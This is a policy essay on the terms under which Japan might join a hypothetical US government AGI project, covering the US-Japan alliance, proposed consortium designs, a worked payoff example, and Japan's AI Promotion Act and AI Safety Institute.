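# Japan between the US alliance and its own AI capacity: on what terms would it join an American AGI project?

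## The question and the background it needs

Japan is a treaty ally of the United States and relies heavily on American companies for advanced AI. In November 2026 its government took two steps that seem to point in different directions. On 15 November Japan joined the United States and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led text on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Ten days later the government showed the ruling party an outline of new national security documents that will call for less reliance on other countries' AI, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

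The two steps fit together if Japan wants to stay close to Washington while keeping some AI capacity of its own to fall back on. Signing a declaration does little to make that difficult. Doing both would be much harder if the US government set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and invited Japan to take part. Such a project is hypothetical. The US government would run or direct it, whereas today's private American laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, choose for themselves what to build. Japan would probably join as a junior partner, meaning a state that contributes to a project and benefits from it but does not control its main decisions. The question is on what terms Japan would accept that position.

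### The alliance

The security treaty between Japan and the United States dates from 1960. Article 5 commits each country to act against an armed attack on either one in territory that Japan administers. Article 6 gives American forces the use of bases in Japan, where roughly 55,000 American military personnel serve, more than in any other foreign country. Okinawa, a small island prefecture near Taiwan, has about 70 percent of the land that those forces use exclusively. The treaty's obligations are deliberately unequal, since Japan provides bases in return for protection but does not have to defend American territory. Since 1970, either government has been able to end the treaty with a year's notice.

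Japan also has no nuclear weapons and depends on the American promise to deter a nuclear attack on it. In June 2026 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) approved proposals for the new security documents that would make that promise more credible. In the same draft, the party warned that no country will help one that lacks the resolve to defend itself, according to *自民党通过“安保三文件”修订建议草案* (2026), a digest of Japanese press reports from the Russian state agency Sputnik. Japan has been spending more on its own defence and reached its target of 2 percent of GDP in fiscal 2025, two years early, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike* (2026).

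Scholars of alliances describe two fears for a state in Japan's position. Abandonment is the fear of being left without support, and entrapment is the fear of being drawn into a partner's conflicts. An AGI project could increase both. If the United States built AGI and did not share it, Japan would face China with weaker tools than its ally had. If Japan joined the project, it would take a side in a technological contest with China, a neighbour and major trading partner. In 2025 China supplied 23.6 percent of Japan's goods imports and bought 17.0 percent of its exports, according to the trade ministry's *経常収支及び対内外直接投資の動向*. The American shares were 11.4 and 18.5 percent. Even the San Francisco Declaration, which mentions no AGI project, was drawn up with China in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

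The alliance already includes cooperation on technology. A Japan-US document of April 2024, held in "The World and Japan" Database (2024), covers work with Australia on autonomy and on drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, as well as cooperation on cyber security. In December 2025 the two governments signed a text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that treats economic cooperation as part of a "Golden Age" of the alliance. A Japanese government would therefore have trouble treating an offer to join an American AGI project as purely commercial. Both governments would know that a refusal could also affect the security relationship.

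### What each country brings

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and nearly all come from a few American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training and running them takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. American firms also lead in compute. Nvidia designs most of the chips, although TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan.

Japan's strength is earlier in the supply chain. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers build chips. Japanese firms also produce most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits onto a wafer, and Tokyo Electron dominates the market for the machines that apply and develop it. Advanced chip factories could not easily do without these suppliers. Japanese policy aims for "strategic indispensability",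 which means having technologies that other countries cannot do without. Jiji Press reported that the outline of the new security documents includes this aim, alongside heavy investment in automated driving and in physical AI, which is AI that controls robots and other machines.

Sovereign AI is AI built and run within a country, with as little foreign technology as possible. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide how it uses AI and to keep using it, whether or not it builds every part itself. A country can have sovereign AI without much AI sovereignty if its own model is so weak that its companies and ministries still depend on a foreign one. It can also have a good deal of AI sovereignty while using foreign models, provided that nobody abroad can switch them off. Much of what Japan might ask for in an AGI deal depends on which of the two its government cares about more.

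*Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns*, an article on Nippon.com, takes a middle position. It argues that Japan lacks the money and people to compete with the big technology companies in every area, so Japanese firms should use the best foreign services now while the country invests in the few areas it most needs to protect. If the government agrees, it has less reason to see joining an American project and running a domestic AI programme as competing choices.

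### The digital deficit

The digital deficit is the gap between what Japan pays abroad for digital services and what it earns by selling them. It was ¥6.7 trillion in 2025, slightly less than the year before, according to Kugo (2026), in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴*, a study from the Institute for International Monetary Affairs in Tokyo. The Japan Times (2025) reported a preliminary figure of ¥6.65 trillion for 2024, more than triple that of 2014. In 2025, a record year for tourism, Japan's travel surplus (what foreign visitors spent there minus what Japanese travellers spent abroad) was almost exactly as large as the digital deficit.

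The number is a crude measure of dependence on AI, though. About ¥2.5 trillion of it falls under professional and management consulting, which is mostly online advertising. Another ¥2.4 trillion is for telecommunications, computer and information services, which includes cloud computing and AI subscriptions. The remaining ¥1.8 trillion or so is for royalties and licence fees, such as those for Windows. AI is still a modest part of the total, but it could grow quickly. In an example from the Nippon.com article, 30 million people in Japan subscribe to foreign AI services at ¥3,000 a month, which would add more than ¥1 trillion a year to Japan's payments.

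The deficit is also not obviously harmful. Japan can afford it, since its current account, which counts all trade and income from abroad, showed a record surplus of ¥32.2 trillion in 2025. *Gains from Digital Services Imports in Japan*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), takes a benign view of the deficit. Its surveys found that Japanese exporters consider imported digital services critical to their competitiveness, so barriers against those services would hurt Japan's own exports. An interruption from the American side would hurt the same exporters, and no trade balance measures that exposure.

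Japanese ministers tend to worry about this kind of exposure. In June 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, warned that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it fell behind (Stanciuc 2026, *Japan risks becoming an 'AI colony', its digital minister warns*). Matsumoto was defending a bill to loosen consent rules for using data, so the phrase also served his case in parliament. Even so, a cabinet minister was describing dependence as a question of power.

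### Four kinds of access

"Access to American AI" can mean very different things. Suppose a hospital in Osaka uses an American model to turn doctors' notes into letters for patients.

In the simplest arrangement, access through a paid service, the hospital pays a monthly fee and sends its notes over the internet to the company's servers. The hospital gets the newest model with no effort, but the company can raise the price, change the model overnight or close the account. An order from the US government could have the same effect.

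The hospital might instead insist that the model run in a Japanese data centre. Patient records would then stay in the country, and a broken undersea cable would no longer stop the work. But the American company would still control the software and the licence, and American law would still bind the company, so local hosting would do little to change who could end the service.

If the hospital, or a Japanese ministry acting for it, holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can run the model without the company that made it. The letters would keep coming even if the company or Washington cut off all contact, as long as Japan had enough compute. But the hospital would not get the next model, and its copy would soon be outdated because the field moves so fast. Makers of frontier models guard their weights closely because weights are easy to copy and hard to take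 back.

Last, Japan might have a say in how the model is built and used, which no customer has, however large the contract. It could help decide which Japanese medical texts the model is trained on, what tests it must pass before release, and who may use it for what purposes.

These four can't be ranked so that each includes the ones below it. A government could sit on a project's board without ever receiving the weights, or hold the weights of last year's model without having a say in this year's. An offer that sounds generous ("full access for our allies") might be a discounted paid service. The differences would matter far more for an AGI project than for a hospital's letters, because a state might come to run its defence, research and much of its economy on the system the project produced.

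Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the Osaka hospital could run one now without any negotiation. Such models are part of Japan's outside option, which in bargaining theory means what a state would have if it declined a deal. A state with a better outside option can ask for more. Japan's outside option is awkward because the strongest open-weight models come from China, which Japan's security policy treats as its main challenge. A capable Japanese model would improve the outside option even if it never caught up with the American ones.

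### The government that would decide

Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 and won a landslide in the February 2026 election. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the LDP now holds more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house. Under the constitution, a majority of that size can override the upper house's rejection of an ordinary bill. Treaties are easier to approve, because the lower house's decision stands if the upper house disagrees or fails to act within thirty days. If joining an AGI project required a treaty or stricter secrecy laws, the opposition could delay the government but probably could not stop it. The terms Japan sought would then mostly reflect what the cabinet and the LDP wanted, but only while the LDP kept this majority, and an AGI project might easily last longer than that.

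This government's aims are twofold, like the two steps of November 2026. It seeks closer economic and military ties with Washington and has taken on a pledge to invest $550 billion in the United States. Takaichi's hawkish remarks about Taiwan have already brought diplomatic and economic reprisals from Beijing, so the government knows the risks of siding with Washington. At home, the cabinet has approved a strategy for ¥370 trillion of public and private investment in AI, semiconductors and other industries through fiscal 2040 (Li 2026, *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*). The state has also committed up to ¥1 trillion to a Japanese AI model, partly to rely less on American and Chinese ones (Chen 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*).

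Fear of AGI would probably play a small part in Japan's decision. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* finds the Japanese public more optimistic about AI's future effects than Western publics, with almost no discussion of strict rules to prevent a threat to humanity's survival. The paper links this outlook to Japan's preference for soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary commitments that carry no penalties. A Japanese cabinet would be more likely to negotiate over control, cost and secrecy than to refuse because it believed nobody should build AGI. This is a guess based on public attitudes, which could change quickly if AGI looked close.

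### An answer by inference

The United States has not invited Japan to join an AGI project, so Japan has given no reply. Its terms have to be inferred from written proposals for an AGI project with allies, Japan's laws and plans, its diplomatic record, its public spending, its reaction when the United States restricted access to frontier models in June 2026, the terms it accepted in earlier joint projects, and its bargaining position. A trillion yen of spending, or a binding contract with a partner who might withdraw, is better evidence of what a government will accept than a declaration, which commits it to very little.

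## Designs for an American AGI project and the place they give allies

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations that month, as MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported. The commission wanted Congress to pay for broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, according to the text quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, an online discussion of the report. The commission can only advise, and it was still pressing lawmakers to act in February 2025, according to Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

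Two federal efforts since then sound similar. The Department of Energy began the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Penn State, one of the universities taking part, describes it as a platform for scientific research that combines AI with supercomputers, quantum systems and advanced instruments. Its budget is $5 billion (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*), which is small beside the more than $109 billion that private American investors put into AI in 2024 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*). In its first year the mission supported 297 projects under the label "Super Intelligence for science" (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). The label is weak evidence of the mission's aim, since President Trump has been trying to rename AI in general "super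 intelligence".

Japan has already joined the Genesis Mission as its first international partner, through a $1 billion agreement between the US Department of Energy and Japan's education and trade ministries, according to the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. *DOE, Japan Launch $1B Partnership Under Genesis Mission* (Jamison, June 2026) reports that the agreement brings laboratories from both countries into 11 joint research teams. So Tokyo will join an American government AI programme early and have its ministries sign the agreement. But joint scientific research involves far less secrecy and power than a share in AGI would.

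The "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 is a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton heads it, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump announced it a week after AI executives signed a voluntary accord under which their companies would largely police themselves. An administration that accepts this arrangement is some way from running an AGI project. But a sudden advance in AI could change minds in Washington within months, and officials in a hurry would probably turn to an existing design.

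### A national project

The simplest design gives allies no role. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what the commission's proposal might become. The US government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to send AI chips to a guarded compound in the desert. Top researchers there would try to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, so that the United States could hold a monopoly on it. Washington alone would make the decisions. The model weights would presumably stay in the compound, and allies would receive whatever Washington chose to give them.

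The original Manhattan Project shows the risk for a junior partner. Britain joined it under the Quebec Agreement of 1943 and sent many of its best physicists. Despite this contribution, Congress cut Britain off from nearly all American nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, which helped it regain close cooperation in 1958.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the national project in order to reject it. Their main objection is that China would not wait for the United States to finish. Satellites could easily find the compound, and a rival that feared American domination, or an American loss of control over the AI, would try to stop the work. It could bribe insiders, corrupt the training data, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Supporters of a national project can reply that China will build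 AGI whether or not the United States does, so holding back would only give up the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt this because they find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American crash programme could itself set off a race.

Instead of a monopoly, Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to deter one another by threatening sabotage, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Companies would go on building AI in several countries, each country would guard its own weights and chips, and the benefits would go to whoever used AI best. Japan would have no joint project to join and would go on buying access as it does now. Sabotage may lead to war, however. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a study of how states would behave if nothing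 restrained the race, predicts that a country about to lose for good may strike while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments can make escalation less likely by agreeing in advance what each step means, relying on cyberattacks instead of missiles, and building data centres far from cities. Japan would find it hard to build data centres far from cities because it has less empty land than the United States or China.

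### A consortium with weighted votes

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has produced the most detailed design with a place for Japan. The design copies Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States could have built that network alone, but it chose partners mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

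Japan was a founding member of Intelsat in 1964, along with Canada, Australia and a group of European countries. Votes were based on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed a further 12.5 points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5. Washington had insisted on including the three as a counterweight to the Europeans. If the Europeans all objected to one of these decisions, the United States could still pass it after sixty days, but only with the votes of all three, so it needed even Japan's tiny share.

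The terms also improved. The founders had signed only interim agreements, which promised a later negotiation of permanent ones. In 1970 Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that the drafting group worked from, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent. Japan had accepted a junior position in an American-led project and later helped loosen American control. But the promise of a second negotiation was valuable because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A lead in AGI might grow, as Forethought concedes, and then Japan would be weaker at the second negotiation than at the first.

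Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history, though it calls the draft unfinished and probably wrong in its details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would have 52 percent, and the other eight founders would divide 15 percent, less than 2 percent each on average. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models on their own would receive 10 percent between them, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

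The United States would decide most questions alone. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so Japan could block a decision with three other founders. But the proposal's own draft treaty omits the founders' requirement and keeps only the two-thirds of votes. Under that rule, the United States could make every major decision without any ally's support if companies bought the whole 23 percent of shares on sale. Companies may not vote, so the United States would then hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes, or 67.5 percent.

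The design also gives allies physical safeguards. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the data centres would be on the territory of founders other than the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to a switch to shut the machines down. Members would have the right to buy frontier chips and would receive profits in proportion to their investment. Non-members that refrained from training frontier models would get restricted paid access, a small share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that refused this condition would lose all AI-related trade.

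These terms would also restrict Japan's own AI programme. Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Japan could keep a domestic model as insurance only if it stayed below the limit.

Forethought proposes the split weights and the shutdown switches because the United States might otherwise take over once AGI worked. These safeguards are better than a promise but incomplete, since a model has to exist in usable form somewhere in order to run, and half of the machines would be on American soil. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains why any such deal has to come early. Before anyone has superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent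 chance of all of it, so each has a reason to promise the other a share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason. Japan is badly placed for this kind of bargain even now, because it has almost no chance of winning. It can't offer the Americans insurance against losing, so it would have to offer something else.

Secrecy could also keep Japan out. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought suggested that sharing technology with military uses would be easier if membership were limited to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries that does not include Japan. Japan has a place in the later design because of its chip suppliers, so that place depends on the United States continuing to need them.

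### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose putting AGI under international rather than American control. An international staff would do all of the world's most advanced AI research at a single, heavily guarded facility in a neutral place such as Singapore. Member states would forbid everyone else to train models with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost little to pass on. The proposal includes no voting rule. The consortium would vet research before sharing it even with its own members, so a government could belong for years without seeing the model weights.

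For Japan this would mean giving up large-scale model training at home in exchange for equal benefits and an unknown amount of influence. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree, which is the proposal's greatest weakness because the leading country would have the most to give up. They suggest it could start small, with the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced AI development stopping such training at home, and a treaty might follow. If Washington wanted this, Japan would probably be among the first countries it asked, because a ban would also require control over chipmaking equipment.

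### The vassal's wager

A middle power might also side with a superpower without winning any of these protections. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rivals along the way, and then chooses to respect its ally's independence. At that point the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if the patron behaved badly. Important suppliers of chip technology could delay an AI programme by withholding what they make, but the paper predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains within a handful of years.

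*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, gives a more hopeful example. The United Arab Emirates depends on American AI, but it used its money, energy and location to obtain large concessions, including access to advanced models. Chatham House therefore considers it a valued partner rather than a vassal. The example shows that a junior partner can get good terms while the superpower still needs something from it. It doesn't show what would happen once AI made partners unnecessary, because no country has yet had AI that powerful.

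If the wager is as bad as it looks, middle powers have a reason to work together. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial* introduces a follow-up paper that recommends a binding treaty among them to prevent superintelligence, even without the superpowers at first. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) more modestly proposes small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Forethought would have such a group bargain jointly with Washington before any member joined the American project. Japan did not have that advantage in 1964, when the Europeans negotiated with the Americans as a bloc and Japan was there partly to balance the Europeans.

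### Abandonment and entrapment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder explained in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) why it is hard for an ally to manage its fears of abandonment and entrapment together. A state that fears abandonment can commit itself more firmly to its partner, for example by spending more or backing the partner in a quarrel. But a partner that feels sure of support may take more risks, making entrapment more likely. A state that fears entrapment can keep its distance, but its partner may then decide that it isn't worth defending. Which fear is stronger depends above all on which side needs the other more. Snyder also gave weight to how explicit the commitments are, how far the two countries' interests in a conflict overlap, and how the partner has behaved in the past.

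If the United States were close to having decisive AI, meaning AI that would let it defeat any rival, Japan would need it more, since no other country could offer protection against such a power. The United States might need Japan less, because a country with superintelligence might find substitutes for the Japanese bases and factories that matter to it today. By Snyder's reasoning, Japan's fear of abandonment should then outweigh its fear of entrapment, so Japan should commit more firmly and ask for less.

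The two dangers would come at different times, though. The danger of entrapment is greatest before the AI is finished, when China still has a chance to stop it. Japan is within range of Chinese missiles and hosts American bases, and under a design like Forethought's it might also host some of the project's data centres. The danger of abandonment grows afterwards, when the Americans have what they wanted. An ally that joined early could therefore bear the risk of war and find out only later whether it would share the benefits, so Japan would want some of the benefits early, such as a working copy of each model as the project finished it.

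Snyder's theory also assumes that no state rules over the others. Rendall and colleagues point out that decisive AI could end this condition by putting one state at the top of a hierarchy. An ally would then have a third fear, that its partner would stay and give it orders. This all depends on AI being decisive, which some scholars doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the United States would still need allies much as it does now, and the older form of the dilemma would still apply.

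### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how the fear of abandonment might affect Japan's choice. Suppose full access to the project is worth 80 units to Japan, and joining requires concessions worth 15, such as money and stricter secrecy laws. A domestic AI programme costs 4. If the United States cuts off access, Japan is left with 10 units without a domestic programme and 30 with one. Call the probability of a cut-off *q*.

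If Japan joins without a programme of its own, its expected payoff is 80(1 − *q*) + 10*q* − 15 = 65 − 70*q*. If it joins and keeps its own programme, its expected payoff is 80(1 − *q*) + 30*q* − 15 − 4 = 61 − 50*q*. If it stays out and relies on its own programme, it gets 30 − 4 = 26 whatever the Americans do.

| Probability of a cut-off | Join without a programme | Join with a programme | Stay out |
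|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 56 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 41 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 21 | 26 |

If *q* is the probability of a cut-off, Japan does best to join without its own programme when *q* is below 0.2, to join with one when *q* is between 0.2 and 0.7, and to stay out when *q* is higher. In the middle range, heavy spending on its own AI is consistent with joining the American project. The programme insures Japan against a cut-off. It costs 4 units and saves 20 if a cut-off happens, so it breaks even when *q* is 0.2.

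The programme also lowers the most Japan would concede to join. If *q* is 0.3, Japan with a programme gains from joining as long as its concessions total less than 35 units. If it could not build one, staying out would leave it with only 10 units, so it would accept concessions of up to 49. The programme could therefore spare Japan up to 14 units of concessions, even if the United States never cut off access.

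The quality of the domestic programme matters most in the example. If it left Japan with 15 units after a cut-off instead of 30, it would never be worth keeping alongside the project, and Japan would join without one unless *q* was above about 0.77. There are good reasons to doubt that the programme would be worth much. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises middle powers to secure access to frontier models and not to develop their own, because catching up would be very hard. The programme's cost matters less. It affects when Japan should keep the programme as insurance while in the project, but as long as it is below 14 it does not change the threshold for staying out, because Japan pays for the programme on both sides of that threshold.

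The example also assumes that a domestic programme has no effect on *q*. Washington might see one as a sign of distrust or a risk to secrets. At *q* = 0.3, joining with a programme is worth 46, against 44 without one. If the programme raised the risk to 0.4, joining with it would be worth only 41, and Japan would do better without it. The programme could just as well lower the risk, since there is less point in threatening a country that can manage alone. Japan might not have a free choice, because MAGIC would forbid a large domestic programme and Forethought's consortium would limit its size.

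The example also assumes that staying out would do no diplomatic damage, which is hard to believe of a country that relies on American protection. If a refusal damaged the alliance by 10 units, Japan would join even at a *q* of almost 0.9. The risk of war is a reason to stay out, and the example omits it unless the 15 already includes it. A real cabinet also wouldn't simply compare averages. It might give up much more than 4 to avoid being left with only 10.

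Judging by the designs and the arithmetic, the most important terms to negotiate are who can cut off access, whether Japan may keep a useful programme of its own, and whether major decisions need the consent of several founders or only a share of the votes. Neither shows what Tokyo would do, because no Japanese government wrote the designs and nobody knows what value its ministers would give *q*. The American restrictions of June 2026 gave those ministers one real case to judge by. Japan's laws and plans show more clearly what they were already willing to give up for independence.

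## What Japan's AI law and national plans say

Japan has one general law on AI, the AI Promotion Act, which places most of its duties on the government. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles, and none imposes a fine.

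An American AGI project would probably ask its members to control what AI companies do on their territory. The Japanese government has very little such control today. Since the Act passed, ministers have published plans that go further than it does, above all on dependence on foreign AI.

### What the Act contains

Article 1 says the Act aims to improve citizens' lives and achieve sound economic growth. Article 2 defines AI broadly, as technology that substitutes for human "cognition, inference and judgement". The definition sets no threshold for compute or ability, so the same rules would cover a spam filter and an AGI.

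The principles in Article 3 have more bearing on an AGI project. The first is that Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI at home, partly because AI matters to national security. A cabinet that joined Forethought's consortium or MAGIC would have to explain how the limit on domestic training fitted this principle. A treaty or a later law could override the principle, but opponents in the Diet could still quote it. Article 3 also says Japan should develop AI through international cooperation and try to play a leading role in that cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with being a junior partner, though the article only obliges Japan to try.

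Article 7 requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures, while universities and research institutes need only "endeavor" to do so. The stricter wording for companies matters less than it seems, because a company that refuses faces no penalty. The *APAC AI Monitor* (2025), from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes these duties as non-binding.

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines for AI that follow "the purport of the international norms". Japan helped write some of those norms, including the voluntary Hiroshima code that the G7 agreed in 2023. The government adopted its guidelines in December 2025. If the international norms become stricter, it can tighten the guidelines without going back to the Diet, but they still would not be legally binding.

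Article 16 is the closest the law comes to an enforcement power. The government must follow AI developments at home and abroad and analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. It can then give advice and guidance to the companies or institutes involved.

The Act also created the AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the AI minister are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts the Basic Plan, the national AI strategy, which the cabinet must then approve. Since the two bodies have the same members, approval is close to a formality. An offer to join an AGI project would presumably go to these ministers too, so Japan would not need a new body to consider it.

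### A harmful model

Suppose a foreign start-up releases a model in Japan that clones singers' voices, copies famous cartoon characters and helps unskilled users break into banks' computers.

Under the Act, officials could ask the company how it trained the model and what safeguards it had built in. They could also study the harm, warn the public and advise the company to fix the model. If the company did nothing, the government could publish its name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers. Article 16 also mentions "other necessary measures" but sets no penalty for ignoring them. The government could not use the Act to fine the company or order it to withdraw the model, and it would have had no right to test the model before release.

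Other laws would fill some of the gap. *Overview of Japan's AI Governance* (Gujima, 2025) explains that Japan combines guidelines with existing laws for particular sectors. The owners of the cartoon characters could sue under the Copyright Act. The singers could try to sue over their voices, but the law is less clear, and the government was still working on guidance in July 2026. Police could investigate anyone who used the model to break into a bank, and the bank might also seek damages from the company. A study group at the trade ministry has drafted a guide to who is liable when AI causes harm, but the courts would make the final decision.

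Most of these remedies come after the damage, and several apply to the user rather than the company. They would also be hard to enforce against a start-up with no office or assets in Japan. If the company had published the model's weights, it could not recall them.

In one real case, a foreign company's video generator produced clips that resembled famous Japanese works, and requests from the government or the ruling party led to some improvement, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). Informal pressure can work on a company that wants to keep doing business in Japan, but it would probably have much less effect on one that doesn't.

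The European Union relies on binding risk tiers and fines, according to a comparison with Japan by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. Japanese officials would have to persuade a company with one of the most capable general-purpose models to cooperate, whereas the European Commission can demand documents, test the model, order the company to withdraw it and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

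The LDP argues in its white paper that in an emergency Japan must not know less than the United States, Europe and China, whose governments have broad legal powers to get information. It asks the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that ignore requests under Article 16 in bad faith. It also wants the office to keep examining whether operators of especially important AI should have to report on their safety arrangements.

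The Japanese government's weak powers over AI companies would also be a problem in an AGI project. If a company in Hokkaido began a training run above the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, the current Act would let the government ask it to stop but not force it to. Joining the project would therefore require a new law. The LDP has the votes to pass one, but doing so would be a sharp break from how Japan has governed AI so far.

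### The AI Safety Institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the government's main source of technical advice on how safe AI models are. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations set it up in February 2024, according to its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The institute's job is to support the government, collect information about AI safety and take part in international work on the subject.

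AISI is not a regulator. The AI Promotion Act does not mention it or give it any powers, although the LDP credits the Act with giving the institute a legal footing. A company could refuse to let AISI examine an unreleased model without breaking any rule in the Act.

Much of the institute's early work was guidance for others. In 2024 it published a guide to what safety evaluations should cover and another on red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The cabinet gave it a harder job in *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). AISI is now supposed to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, assess how good they are at cyberattacks, and help the government share information in a crisis. The cabinet wants it to "establish and strengthen" its technical evaluation capabilities, which suggests that some did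 not exist yet.

AISI will need more people for this. The December 2025 plan aimed for about 200 staff, roughly the size of the British institute, according to the company blog Timewell. The July 2026 plan promises more technical staff but gives no number. The LDP also uses the British institute as its benchmark. It wants AISI to offer high, flexible salaries to experts from Japan and abroad and to borrow more officials from the ministries.

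AISI's growth could affect how much Japan would gain from joining an AGI project. A founder of Forethought's consortium that could not test a model would have to trust the American results, and its vote on deployment would be worth much less. Two hundred good evaluators would cost far less than a Japanese frontier model and might give Japan more influence inside the project. Japan would still have to negotiate the evaluators' access to the model before joining, because nothing in Japanese law would provide it.

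### From "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty"

The cabinet approved the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. According to the Cabinet Office, the plan's main aim was to get a hesitant country to use AI. It presented AI as an answer to a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. Officials were to set an example by using a government system called GENAI, and Japan was to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Security was also a consideration, as Timewell reports that Prime Minister Takaichi called the planned spending crisis-management investment.

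The LDP published its white paper five months later, in May 2026. The party considered the usual debate about sovereign AI too narrow, because people had reduced it to whether Japan owned a general-purpose model. A country could own one and still depend on foreign chips, cloud services or data. The party therefore proposed moving from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty", which it defined as "neither complete domestic self-sufficiency nor full dependence on others".

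In practice, this means choosing where to be independent. The Liberal Democratic Party wants Japan to be able to replace foreign technology, or to survive losing it, in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research. Private companies can use the best technology from any country. Although the party leads a nationalist government, it warns against "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism". This division helps an American project, because the LDP has no objection to American AI in a large part of the economy.

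The party also wants Japan to become more indispensable. It says Japan has 78 percent of the world market for photoresist and 28 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment as a whole, where it ranks second to the United States. It admits that Japan's share is falling in some of the processes where Japan is strong. If the decline continues, Japan would have a reason to negotiate sooner.

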